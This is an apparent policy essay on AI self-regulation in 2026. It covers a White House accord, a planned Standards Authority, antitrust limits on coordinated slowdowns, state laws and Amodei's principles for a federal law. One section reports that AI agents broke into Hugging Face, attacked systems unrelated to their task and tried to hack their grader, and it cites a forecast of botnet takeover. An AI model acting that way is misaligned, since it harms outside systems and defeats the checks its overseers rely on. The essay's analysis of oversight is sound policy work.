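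The proposal is reasonable, since aviation makes a similar distinction. But NASA's system protects individual pilots and mechanics, while the Frontier Model Forum's agreement is between companies. The World Economic Forum suggests a confidential database where AI professionals could raise ethical concerns. The OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring could have reported their concerns to such a database. As in aviation, the protection shouldn't extend to executives who knowingly ignore a danger.

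AI companies share a reputation to some extent, since a disaster at one would probably bring harsh rules for all. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public considered unsafe or untrustworthy. But a developer can win customers after a rival's accident, especially by advertising its own products as safer. And companies that worry mainly about reputation can spend their money on persuading the public. King and Lenox thought this was part of the problem with the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, because the industry was trying to protect its image more than the environment.

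Shared insurance would give AI companies a more direct interest in each other's safety. Suppose five developers had to split the compensation for any major accident equally. If one careless developer caused a $10 billion accident, each would pay $2 billion, so the other four would have a strong reason to inspect it beforehand. But the careless developer would also pay only $2 billion instead of $10 billion, so without inspections and higher premiums for bad results, the arrangement could make it more reckless.

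A strong regulator behind the industry is probably the most important condition for self-regulation to work. When a White House commission considered a body modelled on the nuclear industry's INPO for offshore oil after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, its co-chairman said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). AI has no regulator as strong as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to back a voluntary body. Under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology analysed, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. An industry body's threat to report a careless member to such an agency would therefore have little force.

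AI also lacks agreed measures of safety. The US government's *Aviation Safety* goal was to keep airline deaths below 4.4 per 100 million people on board by September 2025, and anyone could check the result. Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care only because federal law required factories to report their emissions. King and Lenox noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI is currently one of those industries, so a law that made developers report standard measurements would make any voluntary programme much easier to judge.

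INPO's scoring method may offer a partial solution, since it relies heavily on the judgement of experienced inspectors. Experts could grade an AI company's filters and security in a similar way. They would have more trouble grading alignment, because researchers still have no agreed test for it.

Companies in rival countries can still cooperate on safety. INPO runs one of the four regional centres of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, and two Chinese companies belong to it. American and Chinese operators have therefore shared safety information for years, although INPO notes that US export controls have recently limited what it can pass on. AI companies would find this harder, because some safety research also makes models more useful.

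Self-regulation would be harder to enforce for open-weight models. A brokerage needs FINRA's permission to reach its customers, but a developer can put its weights on the internet without anyone's approval. An AI industry body could pressure that developer only through something the developer still needs, such as computing power, business customers or government contracts. The pressure would have to come before the release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

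## Joint pledges, an industry standards body and laws

Between July and December 2026, the leading American developers signed two joint pledges and began planning a self-regulatory body, and Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for a federal law. None of this has yet given anyone new power to punish a careless developer, though California, New York and the European Union already have some under earlier laws.

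### What changed the bargaining in 2026

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei acknowledges that OpenAI's agents did little lasting damage when they broke into Hugging Face in July, but their behavior alarmed him. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Damage on that scale would count as severe harm under OpenAI's own definition, though this is one executive's forecast.

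The break-in also affected companies that had no part in it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the European Union and 21 countries called on 22 September for international oversight of frontier AI. By then, every frontier developer could see that a competitor's carelessness might harm it too.

Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had already suggested on 14 July that the United States lead the creation of a joint standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, instead of setting up a new federal agency, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing such a body before Amodei's essay appeared.

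In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for developers to adopt common standards and also to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons: the break-in, and AI's growing role in building its own successors, which had sped up progress since the summer. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He described the evaluators' access as the key step for verification, since nobody can rely on a company's promise to slow down without seeing what happens inside it.

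Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, recalls that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed with Amodei within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. The Trump administration then dismissed the idea as a hoax. Agreeing in public committed the executives to little, because Amodei hadn't asked them to accept a particular limit by a particular date.

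Opposition from Nvidia and Meta had more practical effect. The White House had drafted an executive order to create a regulator run jointly by government and industry. The plan stalled after Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg publicly opposed new AI oversight, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. Nvidia's objections may still be right, but they warrant careful examination because it sells the chips that developers use to train models, and a slowdown could reduce its sales.

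### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

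The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risk of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons. They should also stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
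- **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are working.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

On paper, this is better than several earlier promises. It covers training as well as release, so it applies to the stage at which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The outside auditor has to judge whether the controls work, which is more useful than confirming that a company followed its own procedures. The internal team is also an improvement, since most of the published safety frameworks did not provide for internal audit.

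But the companies announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. If an auditor found that a developer's monitoring missed half of all test attacks, the board committee would be expected to have the problem fixed, but nobody outside the company could make it stop training in the meantime. The signatories also didn't specify how well controls must work, so two companies could both comply with very different levels of protection. Han and colleagues found that a pledge needs an effective way to punish cheats, which suggests that this one will mostly bind companies that already meant to comply.

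The participants didn't agree on what they had signed up to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed the agreement was only "a start", as did Zuckerberg. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies taking responsibility for safety themselves. Both readings fit the text of the agreement, which allows that laws may eventually make sense.

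If Sacks's reading prevails, the accord could do harm by making a law seem unnecessary. Membership of Responsible Care may have similarly reassured the public about chemical companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave reporters a different excuse for delay, saying that technological change had made an earlier task force's legislative proposals obsolete.

The six did not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. Microsoft later signed another pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, alongside Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, negotiations began about two months before publication in December, after King Charles III invited companies and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that organises conferences on British-American relations, drafted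 the ten principles, which call for a "human-centred approach" to developing and using AI. An auditor can check whether a company has an independent board committee much more easily than whether its approach is human-centred, so the White House accord is more useful for holding companies to account. The British pledge may still help keep companies talking to each other.

### The planned Standards Authority

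The signatories of the White House accord also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a permanent organisation to do this, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the first detailed account of the plan nine days later. The companies hoped to open the body, which would have no government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had not announced a launch by early December.

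The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set the qualifications for independent auditors. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. This may be its most valuable job, because the record of the 2023 and 2024 pledges suggests that companies keep precise promises better than vague ones. For example, a promise to "protect model weights" could become a requirement that every member have two-person approval in place by a set date.

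The founders still disagree about who should do the testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, but 李 reports that some members of the working group doubt it has enough resources for increasingly complex tests and want the Authority to add its own. An industry body could probably hire specialists faster and pay them more, but it would have a conflict of interest because it would be testing the models of the companies that fund it. The Authority could reduce that conflict by paying for the tests and having a government agency or an independent laboratory choose and run them.

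The choice of staff raises a similar problem. The working group has considered giving leading roles to Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group hadn't formally approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject very well, but METR already reviews Anthropic's risk reports, and Christiano would be advising a body that judges OpenAI. There may be few qualified people without such ties, so the Authority would at least need rules on when people must recuse themselves.

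Nobody has explained how the Authority would enforce its rules. It would copy FINRA's structure but lack FINRA's main source of power, because an AI company expelled from the Authority could carry on as before. The founders had first wanted a body with federal oversight, which might have solved this. Without that oversight, they could try to get large customers, cloud providers and insurers all to require the Authority's certificate, so that losing it would cost a developer real money. The companies haven't announced any such arrangement yet.

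### Whether the Authority would entrench its founders

Some people in the industry worry that the Authority would make it harder for competitors to enter the market, especially developers of open-weight models, who might have little say in the rules. The founders would define a "frontier model" and decide which tests it must pass. For example, a rule that every frontier model must run behind a filter its developer controls would be a sensible safeguard against biological weapons, but it would also rule out open-weight models. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports the same worry about competition in response to the companies' wider push for regulation.

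Someone who worked with the Frontier Model Forum made a different criticism, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to answer public concern without solving the underlying problem. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Forum, so they need to show what the Authority could do that the Forum can't.

Defenders of the plan can reply that it would apply only to the most capable models. The working group doesn't expect Meta or most open-weight developers to be in the first round of evaluations, though any developer whose model reached the threshold could be included later. Rules that bind only the leaders would do little to keep out small rivals, and may help them by slowing the leaders down.

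This reply works for now but gets weaker over time. If the Authority fixed its threshold at the level of today's leading models, some open-weight developers would reach it within months and be bound by rules they had no part in writing. The founders could answer much of the criticism by giving competitors and outside experts votes before then, publishing the evidence for each threshold, and letting developers appeal to someone the founders don't pay.

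The US Supreme Court dealt with this kind of abuse in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards association's annual meeting with new members, who voted to keep a rival's plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. The steel companies argued that plastic was a fire hazard, but the Court held that they weren't immune from competition law, even though the association was writing a safety standard. The founders of an AI standards body would face the same legal risk if they used it to exclude a competitor.

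### What competition law allows

Competition law (antitrust in the US) also limits what rivals can agree to do. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Anyone who wins a private antitrust lawsuit can usually recover three times their loss.

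The legal risk therefore depends heavily on what the companies agree to do:

| What rivals do together | Likely legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about attacks and jailbreaks | Low | It helps each company protect its own product |
| Agree on tests and minimum safeguards | Moderate | Courts often accept technical standards, unless they exclude rivals unfairly |
| Agree to delay models or limit their abilities | High | It resembles an agreement to limit output |
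| Ask the government to require any of these | Very low | American law protects joint appeals to government |

AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety reasons might struggle to defend the agreement under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court struck down the ban and rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they said that racing is dangerous. They could try to distinguish their case by showing that the agreement made products better, but the precedent is a serious obstacle.

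Nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the first test of this issue. The plaintiffs claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. Suppose 10 million subscribers each lost $2 a month for six months because their subscriptions improved more slowly. They would lose $120 million in total, and the companies could owe triple that, or $360 million. The plaintiffs would first have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, since companies that do so independently break no law.

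A conditional commitment, such as a public offer to slow down if others do, could help a plaintiff argue that the companies had reached an understanding. Promises about safeguards should carry less of this risk than promises about speed.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and the Trump administration suspected them of trying to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted their sincerity, because they were asking for stricter safety regulation at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose ways to organise safety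 talks without an exemption.

A company that believes a slowdown is urgent could reasonably want both a law and permission to act with its rivals until Congress passes one, though Ferguson's suspicion is understandable. The stronger objection is that a broad exemption would be hard to supervise, because rivals who can lawfully discuss when to release their models may also end up discussing prices and customers.

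In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a narrower proposal, which Mills describes as an exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. It would protect only the least risky kind of cooperation, so it would be easier to pass than a broad exemption but would not protect an agreement about pace.

Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most safety work. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more coordination than the debate suggests. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though a favourable answer doesn't stop private lawsuits. A 2004 law can also limit the damages that standards bodies face if they are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. The law doesn't protect participating companies,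 but it gives the founders of the Standards Authority a good legal reason to share control of the body.

Lawyers and economists still disagree about agreements on pace. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether courts should treat a joint slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or as something that needs special protection. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The simplest solution would be a law that sets the pace, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other.

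### How laws turn frameworks into duties

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

But a company can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its promise to pause even if the law had made that promise binding. The law is more useful against unexplained changes, like those xAI made to its framework in 2025. A developer might also promise less in the first place to reduce its risk of breaking a promise.

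The penalties are tiny for companies of this size. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion when it went public in November, so a $1 million fine would be less than a millionth of its value. Publicity and the evidence that a public violation would give other plaintiffs may deter companies more than the fines do.

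Ordinary law can reach further. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). If the case depends on what OpenAI could foresee, the emails in which employees warned executives about poor monitoring could become important evidence. OpenAI also faces a class action over the attack. Duball reports that it relies on a state law against computer crime, and that the plaintiffs reject the defence that the agents acted on their own. If courts agree with the plaintiffs, a developer won't be able to avoid responsibility by saying that nobody told its models to attack.

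Lawsuits usually come after the harm, which limits how well they protect against catastrophe. A company that caused a pandemic could never pay for the damage, so it would give the risk too little weight even if it expected to lose in court. But the threat of being sued for smaller accidents can make a company install safeguards that also prevent larger ones.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but stricter in some ways. From January 2027, it will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Both laws would be more effective if legislators had kept mandatory outside evaluation.

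The European Union backs its voluntary code of practice with a law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and following the code is one accepted way to show that they have done so. A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but must still obey the Act. The European Commission can fine violators up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue and can have a model restricted or withdrawn. This is the clearest existing example of an industry standard with a strong regulator behind it, though the Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026.

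The US federal government has no comparable law, but it has sometimes acted as if it did. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary system for giving the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

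The government can already stop a release informally, at least for a few weeks. But developers can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials acted because of danger, politics or a competitor's complaint. One of the main benefits of a written law would be to make it clearer which safeguards companies should build.

### Amodei's five principles for a federal law

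By 30 November, Amodei had signed the White House accord and his company was helping to create the Standards Authority. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that day, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His reason, quoted by Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, was that "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public, even if most companies are careful.

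He proposed five principles for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic is already taking voluntary steps in the same direction:

| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's closest step so far |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Regular public Risk Reports |
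| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with government power to block releases and internal training | A pause in general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside the company with access similar to an employee's | Evaluators have begun work |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much more capable model can help improve its successors | A wait of 14 days |
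| Pacing the frontier | Capability thresholds that block training or deployment without matching gains in safety | A delay of at least six weeks before training its next model |

The power to block internal training is the most important change, because models can do harm before release. No American law grants this power. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a clearly defined process so that they aren't arbitrary or secret, which is a sensible response to how the government has handled releases so far. The agency would need many more experts. If five developers each started four major models a year, it would have 20 cases to review annually, not counting internal deployments.

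The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little or no human involvement. Parekh reports that Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with Anthropic's own 14. Over six generations of models, the legal waits would total 12 to 18 months, while Anthropic's would total 12 weeks. Anthropic lets its staff use a new model for safety and security work during its own wait.

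That exception is reasonable, since researchers can use the time to find faults in the model. But safety research can also make models more useful, and a company might label some of its capability work as safety work. A company could also release several small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Evaluators inside the company would be much more likely to notice either tactic than an agency that only read the company's reports.

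Limits on overall capability would be harder to write, because there is no agreed measure of it. Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure based on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. This could capture progress in pretraining, but a company can also make a model more capable with reinforcement learning, better tools or large teams of agents. A limit on perplexity alone might push developers toward those methods. Thresholds for particular dangers, such as the ability to attack well-defended systems, would more directly address the harms the law is meant to prevent.

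Lotz reports that Amodei wants a federal law to set mainly a minimum standard, so that states could pass stricter rules. He also opposes giving companies that comply with the law immunity from lawsuits. These positions make the proposal look less like an attempt to protect Anthropic, since a company that wanted only to limit its obligations would ask for a single national rule and protection from liability.

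Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability researchers. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and now keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters. These steps are expensive, so they are better evidence of commitment than an essay. But Amodei calls them experiments, the company can end them at any time, and it hasn't promised to keep waiting 14 days if a competitor catches up.

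Zvi Mowshowitz strongly supports the positions on state law and liability. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he objects to Amodei's "race to the top" because it also pulls rivals into a faster race, and he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". If he is right about those practices, a law requiring every company to copy them would reduce the risk, but not nearly enough. The government's power to block training would then matter more than any of Anthropic's own steps, because regulators could demand stricter practices than Anthropic's.

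Others worry that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a 90-day delay could use up between a quarter and half of it if Chinese developers did not slow down too. He wants to offset this with stricter controls on chips, blocks on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection of model weights. These measures could gain time, but they might also make Chinese leaders less willing to cooperate on safety. In September, the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small step towards such cooperation.

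Congress is unlikely to pass anything like the full proposal soon. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Trump opposes new regulation and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so many Republicans would have to support it. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety. Representative Lori Trahan has already updated her FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal floor and treat recursive self-improvement as a separate category of catastrophic risk.

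California may act sooner. In November, it announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues. These resemble parts of Amodei's plan. Because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, a state law could bind most of the leading American developers without federal legislation, unless Congress stopped states from regulating frontier AI. It would have much less influence over a Chinese company that published its model weights from abroad.
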